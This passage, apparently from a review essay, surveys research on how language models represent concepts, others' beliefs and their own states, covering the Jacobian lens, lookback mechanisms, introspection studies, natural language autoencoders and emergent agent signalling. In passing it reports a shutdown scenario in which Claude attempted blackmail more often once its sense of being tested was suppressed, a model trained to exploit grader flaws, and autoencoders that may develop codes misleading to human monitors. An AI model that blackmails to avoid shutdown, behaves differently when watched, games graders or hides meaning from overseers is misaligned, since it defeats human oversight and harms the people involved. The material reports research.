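With k = 1, the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. With k = 20, for example, 12 would score only 0.44, but another wrong answer, 19, would score 0.93. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

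At various points in training, the researchers disabled the parts of the network that carried out this method, and separately disabled everything else, to trace how the network changed. The network had the general method before it became nearly perfect on new sums. It reached that accuracy only as training removed the memorized answers. This network is a real counterpart of the program EQUATION, although it is tiny and does only one thing.

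Large models rarely work so neatly. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate the sum at around 92 and others to work out its final digits, and together they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, range from general rules to crude shortcuts, and seem to have no central control. Even the Othello network appears to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, when simpler rules may be enough.

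A model can also fail at a task despite having a mechanism that handles it correctly. Researchers found a circuit in a language model that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises about apples than one with sensible premises. Something similar may happen with beliefs. A model might have a mechanism that tracks what Sam can see, but also a tendency to predict that characters in such stories are wrong. If that tendency determined its answer when her bag was transparent, the model would get her belief wrong. We would then have good reason not to rely on the model, but its failure would be weak evidence that it can't represent what Sam sees.

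### The Jacobian lens

Even mechanisms that work in parallel may need a way to share their results. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for one in Anthropic's Claude models. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that specialized processes do most of the brain's work outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to many of these processes at once.

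Because people can usually put conscious information into words, the researchers looked for internal states that dispose a model to say particular words, either immediately or later. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures the effects of tiny changes. If raising one number in an internal state by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.003, the rate of change is 0.3. A Jacobian matrix is a table of all such rates. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues computed

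J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

where h(ℓ, t) is the internal state at layer ℓ and position t in the text, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E means the average over positions and over a thousand texts. Multiplying an internal state by J(ℓ) estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's normal output step then turns the result into a score for every token, and the researchers read the tokens with the highest scores. They took an average because, in any single text, a state might lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text.

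One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the internal state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

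The researchers use the term J-space for the part of an internal state that a few of these word directions can express. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal states, but it had a disproportionate effect. In another experiment, they built representations of the unstated concept without using the lens and split each into a J-space part and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time.

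A model can use the same direction to answer several kinds of question. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" one changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

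Some tasks don't depend on the J-space, even when it contains the relevant word. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
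| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after someone inserts a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Nearly the same pattern appeared with eight passages. The model evidently writes Spanish using another representation of the language, so testing only its fluency would reveal little about the one it uses to answer questions.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more generally, by removing the ten strongest word directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, find answers in a passage, pick the odd one out, classify sentiment and judge whether sentences were grammatical. But it did much worse at multi-step questions, analogies, simple ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia, scoring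 well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its math performance dropped less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in trivia scores. The exam questions were multiple-choice, while the trivia questions required the model to produce an answer, so the J-space may matter more for producing a fact than for recognizing it. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

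### How much like a human workspace?

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the finding a landmark because it gives the theory a mechanistic version that researchers can test. They are most interested that the workspace emerged from training rather than design. They think the models meet one of their two criteria for a conscious machine, that information be available for flexible use throughout the system. They see only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring.

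Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the first draft of the paper hadn't shown all-or-nothing entry into the J-space. When a person sees a barely visible image, brain activity tends either to surge and spread or to die away, with little in between. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of the inputs for two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the internal state settled close to one country or the other.

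Another concern was capacity, since about 25 word directions are typically active at once, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But many of the words overlap in meaning. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six remained in the J-space at a time, counting all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Other differences are harder to remove. The brain keeps information active through loops of connections, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a transformer's many layers and its rereading of its own output may partly make up for this. Claude also has no body, and conversations don't change its weights, so it keeps no lasting memory of events. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time.

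These reservations matter for whether Claude is conscious, but much less for whether it can use a concept. A model doesn't need a body or a lasting memory to get from "spider" to "8". The reservations matter more to someone who thinks understanding grief requires having felt it.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues question whether there is a single workspace. They accept that some of the model's representations are available for both reasoning and report, but these might work through separate mechanisms, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. The lens selects directions that strongly affect what the model says, so it isn't surprising if they also have wide effects inside the model. Beckmann and Queloz's picture of many loosely connected mechanisms could therefore be largely right even if the swaps work exactly as reported.

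### Keeping track of who knows what

To understand another agent, a model needs usable inner states about what that agent knows, not only about things like spiders and street maps. In an early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues looked for such states in attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. They trained linear probes on each head to detect what a character in a story believed and what an "oracle" who knew the whole story would believe. The oracle's view stands for the model's own. Many heads mainly encoded the oracle's view, but a distinct group encoded both. Changing these representations substantially changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tests.

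A probe can detect a belief inside a model but can't show how the model worked it out. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Meta's Llama 3 70B and two other models. In a typical story given to the models, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If Carla can't see what Bob is doing, the right answer about what she believes his container holds is "unknown".

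The researchers found that the model relies on what they call lookbacks, in which it retrieves stored information by matching labels. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores Carla's label and her container's label together with the second drink. When a question asks about Carla and her container, the model copies their labels to the end of the prompt and uses attention to find the place in the story with matching labels. This retrieves only the label "second drink", which the model uses in a further lookback to retrieve the word "coffee".

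To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on pairs of stories and copied internal states from one run into the other. In one pair, the answer to the original story was "coffee". The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so Carla came first and the answer was "tea". The table gives results for Llama 3 70B from this pair and some others.

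| Internal states replaced | Layers | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 34–52 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Last token of the prompt | After 56 | "coffee" to "tea" |
| The two drinks in the story | 33–38 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' states held fixed | 20–34 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Sentence saying whether one character can see the other | 10–23 | "unknown" to the drink |
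| Question and answer tokens, from a story in which the character can see | After 31 | "unknown" to the drink |

The change to "beer" in the first row is the most informative, because beer was not the correct answer to either story. If the state had already contained the word "tea", the model would have output "tea". The state evidently contained something like "the first drink", which was beer in the original story. After layer 56, the same replacement produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

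These steps are not specific to beliefs, since the model could use the same labels to answer "What did Carla pour?" The sentence about who can see whom is a better test. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the states for this sentence alone had no effect, and neither did replacing those for the question and answer alone, but replacing both changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Prakash and colleagues infer that the model matches a label in the sentence with a later copy of it, and uses the match to fetch information about the character being watched. Because there were only two characters, they couldn't establish exactly what it fetches.

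This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's inner states track what someone else is in a position to know. But the model was told explicitly who could see whom, so it didn't have to infer this from, say, Bob leaving the room. Characters in these stories either know what a container holds or have no idea, so none of them has a false belief like John's about the cat. Prakash and colleagues do report that the mechanism also appears in another collection of stories, BigToM. They used only cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain its successes better than its failures. The mechanism may also not be specific to minds, since Sahin and colleagues found in 2026 that parts of a model that respond to an outdated belief also respond to an outdated photograph.

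The Jacobian lens has so far provided less evidence on this question, since none of the fourteen tasks in the main suppression experiment was a false-belief test. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked models to describe what it is like for someone to wait by the phone for news they are dreading. With part of the J-space suppressed, the descriptions were still detailed and about the person but read more like logs of events. The suppression may have changed how the models write about people rather than what they can work out about them.

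Another experiment comes closer to showing that a model recognizes someone's intentions. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognizing that someone has staged a situation is close to recognizing why a speaker produced a message, which Grice required of an audience. But the model could also represent the text as fictional without representing a person who wrote it for a purpose.

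The lens can't settle this, because it lists words without showing how they are connected. After the story about John and the cat, the list might include both "box" and "basket", but it wouldn't show which one holds the cat and which one John thinks holds it. The lookback experiments do trace such connections, so they could complement the lens. Researchers could use them to find the state that links John to the basket, then replace the basket with, say, a drawer. If the model still answered that the cat was in the box, but now predicted that John would search the drawer, tell a visitor that the cat was there, and be surprised not to find it, the model would have a representation of John's belief that it could use as flexibly as it uses "France".

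## Models that report on their own states and on those of other models

Tracing how a model represents John's belief requires running the model many times and copying many internal states. Asking the model would be far easier. Language models readily describe what they are thinking and why they gave an answer, but these descriptions are weak evidence about what happens inside them.

A model trained on people's writing about their own thoughts and feelings learns to produce similar reports, whether or not they are true of the model. Even a true report may not come from introspection. If GPT-4o states that it is GPT-4o, the statement probably comes from its training examples or its prompt.

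### Knowing oneself better than an outsider does

You usually know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your behavior or what you tell them. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to explain why it matters for language models. If an outsider with the same public evidence can work out a model's state as well as the model can, the model's report is not evidence of introspection.

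Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. For *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), researchers asked models to write "factual" or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs. A model that had written a factual sentence generally reported a low temperature. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. They apparently inferred it from the style of the request or the sentence, as any outsider could.

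In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behavior with an outsider's. For example, they asked a model for the second character of its completion to a phrase such as "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". They trained one model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained a different model, M2, on the same facts about M1. Then they tested how well both predicted M1's behavior on new sets of prompts, without written reasoning. If M1's knowledge of itself came only from the training examples, M2 should have done just as well.

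| Whose behavior | Correct predictions by Llama 3.1 70B | Correct predictions by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. The researchers also trained GPT-4o further to behave more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%, although nobody had given it examples of predicting the new behavior.

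Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally works out what it would say and then reports the requested property. That would explain why models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared on a more useful question, whether hints or follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

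M2 might also have done worse simply because it was a very different model from M1. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised this objection and argued that a fair outsider has to be as similar to the model as possible. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. For pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they computed each model's preference from the probabilities it assigned:

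ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Song and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, using the difference in log probability, ΔDirect. If the model assigns the first sentence 50 times the probability of the second, ΔDirect is about 3.9. They also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favored one answer. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a very similar model, by more than the similarity of the two models would predict. The researchers found no such advantage, either for grammar or for questions about which word best continues a text.

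Song and colleagues' method has a weakness, because the more alike two models are, the smaller the advantage either can show in predicting itself. But the models' answers also agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, so they showed little self-knowledge. Both studies may be right, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and GPT-4o scored only 32.6% in Binder's experiment before such training. A stricter version of Binder's experiment would use a model nearly identical to M1 as the outside predictor.

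### Putting a "thought" into a model

Predicting what one would say is different from noticing what is going on inside oneself. To test the latter, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put known states into Anthropic's Claude models, a technique called concept injection:

1. Record the model's internal state just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average state for many other words. What remains is a list of numbers that stands for "bread".
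2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the "bread" numbers to the model's internal states from just before the question until the end of its answer. In control trials, add nothing.

Someone who read only the prompt could not tell whether a concept had been injected. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, where success meant reporting an injection before mentioning the concept and naming the concept correctly. The ordinary Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. If the underlying false-alarm rate were 3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials.

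Lindsey asked the model whether there was an injected thought because naming a concept proves little by itself. If researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because of the push, without having registered anything about its own state. Answering "yes" when asked about an injected thought seems to require more than a push toward a particular word. The injections didn't make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so they were not simply biasing it toward that answer.

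Most trials still failed. In one response, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked afterwards, the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected "bread" into the model's states from before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on something about its earlier states.

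In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent responses, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50. The models correctly named the injected concept much less often, with a maximum of 13.9% at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about 75% of the time.

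Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can tell that something is unusual but not what it is. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses would likely have been related to the injected concept, but they weren't. The models also named the concept much less often when the injection stopped before they began to answer. The correct names may therefore come mostly from the injection pushing the model toward a word, as in the "love" example.

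Even the evidence that models can detect injections needs careful interpretation. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At one of the more convincing settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims.

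Models may also detect more than they report. In both open models, the middle layers favored "yes" far more strongly after an injection than in control trials, even when the final answer was "no". *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that disabling a model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Posttraining may have taught some models to deny having inner states.

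Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether detection has anything to do with a model's awareness of its own states. In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my internal state" and "something is odd" are true on the same trials. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large could do as well in that experiment. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

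Singh and colleagues conclude that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not enough. The model would also need a separate representation *about* its own state. They couldn't test Claude Opus 4.1 because its internal states are not available outside Anthropic, and it might be better at telling odd prompts from injections. The injection experiments so far give good evidence that an altered state can cause a model to report something unusual, but much weaker evidence that models can say what the state is about.

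### Describing a state so that another model can rebuild it

Researchers can train one model to describe another's internal states instead of relying on the second model's account of itself. These descriptions are hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer for most internal states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) get around this by training two models together as a natural language autoencoder. The verbalizer receives an internal state, which is a list of numbers, from a target model and describes it in English. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to rebuild the original numbers.

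Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction,

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the internal state, scaled to a length of 1, z is the verbalizer's description, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average state. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average left an error of 0.8, and using the descriptions cut this to 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75.

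The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer produces nonsense at first, because it has never received an internal state in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin by training both models on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text that led up to each state. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. The verbalizer then tries out descriptions and learns to favor those that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor gets better at using them. For three Claude models, this raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, so training on summaries had already produced roughly half of the final score.

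The descriptions can still capture information that isn't in the text. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". By the end of that line, the description of the model's state already mentioned a rabbit, the word the model would later use for the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's internal state. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The description had evidently captured part of a plan that the model was using.

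### Whether the two models share a private code

The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could end up using text that supports accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader, much as artificial agents that train together can develop signals that no one else can use.

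Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. The reconstructor therefore relied little on any secret pattern in the exact wording or order.

A different kind of code could survive these checks. The verbalizer might write "coffee" whenever a state was about beer and "beer" whenever it was about coffee, while the reconstructor learned to swap them back. A paraphrase would preserve the swap, and the reconstructions would be just as good. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can establish that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. The camera and the robot could likewise earn 1 with either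 code.

Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder that started out making implausible claims achieved nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, even though judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose true content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false claims.

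Dingeto exposed these codes by using a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. The original reconstructor had depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded parts of the description, but the new one depended on only 8% to 23%. The new one still used the true claims, so the drop wasn't simply because it was worse at interpreting descriptions.

Denamganaï tried a similar swap on the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. For Qwen, an outside reconstructor read the descriptions as well as the original did. For Gemma, the original did somewhat better, which suggests a partly private code. But people and other models had trouble with both sets of descriptions because many of the details were wrong.

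### The right topic and the wrong details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the claims in descriptions from four released autoencoders against the text that the target model had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. Even so, another language model given only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

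A false claim can help the reconstructor if it is about the right subject. In one case, the target model's input was about Korean historical records, and the description included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular one, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The claim was still a good clue to the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but that deleting false claims on a related subject hurt more than deleting irrelevant ones. They recommend relying on themes and on claims that recur across neighboring tokens.

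A claim can be true of the model even if the text doesn't support it, as with the planned rabbit. But that hardly accounts for three wrong names for one performer. More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

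Dingeto changed specific claims in the released Qwen descriptions one at a time and found that only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is probably an underestimate, because the test also missed some information that the state was known to contain. The states themselves may partly explain the low figure, since a probe recovered specific facts from them much less accurately than the general topic.

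Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from these descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and false versions with one or two details changed, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". Another model then had to pick the true account using the descriptions. On a scale where 0% is its score with mismatched descriptions and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% with the Qwen descriptions and about 25% with the Gemma ones. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves. Matching a description to the right conversation was much easier than picking the true account, and the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) refers to this contrast.

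These tests are about facts that anyone could get from the conversation. The descriptions would be more valuable if they revealed what the conversation doesn't. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this on Qwen3 8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked the model for a blogger's age group, the historical period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own internal states than from the text. The states apparently contained information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

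The results were worse for the causes of the model's behavior. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. To find out whether the mark had caused a mistake, they removed it and asked again. Early in training, it became easier to tell from the descriptions whether the mark was the cause, but progress then stalled, and none of their changes to the method helped.

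Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the internal states may contain little information about such causes. But in a similar test on his two models, Denamganaï found that a probe could detect from the internal state whether a hint had caused the answer, even though the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint. At least in those models, the internal states did contain this information.

Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by directly rewarding true claims for a short time at the end of training, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

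### What the reconstructor understands

A reconstructor with an FVE of 0.7 is using the content of the descriptions, because without them it could do no better than 0. Dingeto found that its performance held up when he paraphrased the descriptions but fell sharply when he hid their content words. The reconstructor therefore does much more than a robot that turns left at a high beep. It responds to roughly what a description is about, and the mouse experiment suggests that it can still do this when someone has deliberately changed the description.

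But an intelligible message should also let its receiver detect errors, and the reconstructor mostly can't. If changing a specific claim doesn't change its output, it can't distinguish the true version from the false one. Its task is also very narrow, since it only turns text into lists of numbers.

The verbalizer and the network that rebuilds the target model's states both began as copies of that model. They shared a language and much of their internal organization from the start, so their success is weak evidence that unrelated machines could understand each other. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder still works with little loss on lightly retrained versions of its target model, but those versions are also closely related to the original.

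Better evidence comes from a reader that has to use the descriptions for another task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, such as by adding chocolate to recipes. In a typical successful run, Sonnet got Haiku to produce such a recipe, read descriptions of Haiku's internal states, found references to known biases of the graders, and worked out the common cause of the odd behavior. It did not need access to Haiku's training data. Sonnet had never trained with the verbalizer, so it must have been reading the descriptions as ordinary English.

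Sonnet needed only the theme, but a reader who has to know whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright needs more. Reconstruction training does not require the verbalizer to rule anything out. Researchers could instead reward the verbalizer when an unrelated model, reading only the description, picks the true account over a close rival. If the verbalizer privately swapped the words "beer" and "coffee", its score would fall because the unrelated model would choose the wrong drink.

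## Experiments in which artificial agents invent their own signals

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both started out with English. Researchers have also trained agents that start with no language and have to invent signals to earn a reward. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, say this is worth doing because it might help explain how human language evolved and might produce networks that solve problems by communicating with each other and with us. Starting without language also removes a complication, because the signals can't get any of their meaning from human writing.

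### Naming photographs with meaningless symbols

Most of these experiments use a referential game, a version of David Lewis's signaling game in which the sender has to pick out one object for the receiver. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs of 463 kinds of things, such as cats, apples and cars. A round goes like this:

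1. A program picks photos of two different kinds of things, say a cat and a car, and makes one of them the target.
2. The sender sees both photos and knows which is the target.
3. The sender chooses one symbol from a list of 10 or 100, none of which means anything at the start.
4. The receiver sees the symbol and the two photos in random order, and picks a photo.
5. Both agents get 1 if the receiver picks the target and 0 if it doesn't.

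The agents are small neural networks with separate weights. Training makes them more likely to repeat choices that led to a reward. After training, the receiver picked the target 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

One type of sender used only two symbols, which Lazaridou and colleagues found roughly separated living from nonliving things, so the agents had not necessarily invented words for cats and cars. But the symbols can't simply have stood for two fixed classes of targets. If they had, the receiver would have had to guess whenever both photos belonged to the same class, which would happen at least half the time. It could then have been right in at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of rounds. For the agents to reach 99%, the sender's choice of symbol must have depended on how the target compared with the other photo.

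Another type of sender used up to 58 symbols, which matched human categories such as mammals or weapons somewhat better. When the researchers grouped things by the symbol the sender used most for them, 46% belonged to the most common category in their group, compared with about 19% by chance.

The researchers also tried a harder version, in which the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so the agents couldn't rely on details of a particular photo. They still succeeded at least 92% of the time.

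### Communicating about noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both versions of the game and tested the trained agents on random noise. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the receiver picked the target, using the best training run for each version.

| Photos in training | Test: same photos for both agents | Test: different photos | Test: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
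| Same for both agents | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the agents pairs of noise images, which contain no objects, so the agents could not have been naming things. When the target was switched from one image to the other, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases, as one would expect if the agents were comparing some low-level feature of the two images.

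The researchers also measured how similar each agent's internal states were for every pair of photos. The sender's similarities correlated almost perfectly with the receiver's (0.98), but only weakly with those in the agents' input (0.33). The input came from a network trained to recognize objects, so it reflected what was in the photos. Two photos of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. For a photo of a telephone and one of a cabin in a field, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

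These agents did communicate, since the receiver used the symbols to find the target far more often than chance would allow. But their success doesn't show what the symbols were about, and making the game harder may not fix this. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) discusses a game in which the receiver has to find the target among 128 images, and points out that agents could win such games by computing a short code from the pixels, without recognizing anything in the picture.

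### Codes that fail on new objects

People can understand "a purple dotted square" without ever having seen one, because they know what each word contributes. Linguists call a language compositional if the meaning of a phrase depends in this way on the meanings of its parts. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested whether invented codes are compositional.

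The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colors, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent, A-BOT, sees an object. The other, Q-BOT, can't see it but has to report two of its attributes, say color and shape. Q-BOT asks two questions, each a single symbol, and A-BOT answers each with a single symbol. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the remaining 13 or so.

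| Symbols for questions and answers | Does A-BOT remember the first round? | Correct on familiar objects | Correct on new objects | What A-BOT's answers stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | The two together stand for a whole object |
| 3 and 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | The two together stand for a pair of attributes |
| 3 and 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | Each stands for one attribute |

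With 64 symbols, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions. It might answer 14 and then 31 for a filled red triangle, whatever Q-BOT had asked. This works perfectly for objects that the agents have a pair of numbers for, but fails for any other object.

In the last version, Q-BOT used Y to ask about shape and X to ask about color. A-BOT's answer 2 meant "square" after Y, and 4 meant "red" after X. Agents with this code can discuss a red square even if they have never encountered one, but they still failed on about a quarter of the new cases, mostly because A-BOT gave a wrong answer to the right question. Kottur and colleagues conclude that agents don't develop compositional codes unless something forces them to. Their experiment doesn't show which restriction mattered more, because they reduced A-BOT's vocabulary and removed its memory at the same time.

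All three codes are equally intelligible to Q-BOT when the objects are familiar. They differ on a harder test of intelligibility, which is whether the receiver can apply messages to new cases.

### Signaling without listening

In these games, the agents can do better than chance only by communicating. In many other games they can also earn rewards by acting well on their own, and then it is harder to tell whether their messages matter. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two things researchers might find. There is positive signaling if an agent's messages depend statistically on what it has observed or on what it does. There is positive listening if some message m changes the receiver's behavior compared with an empty message:

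‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0.

Here o is what the receiver observes, π is the rule it follows when acting, and the bars measure the distance between the resulting courses of action.

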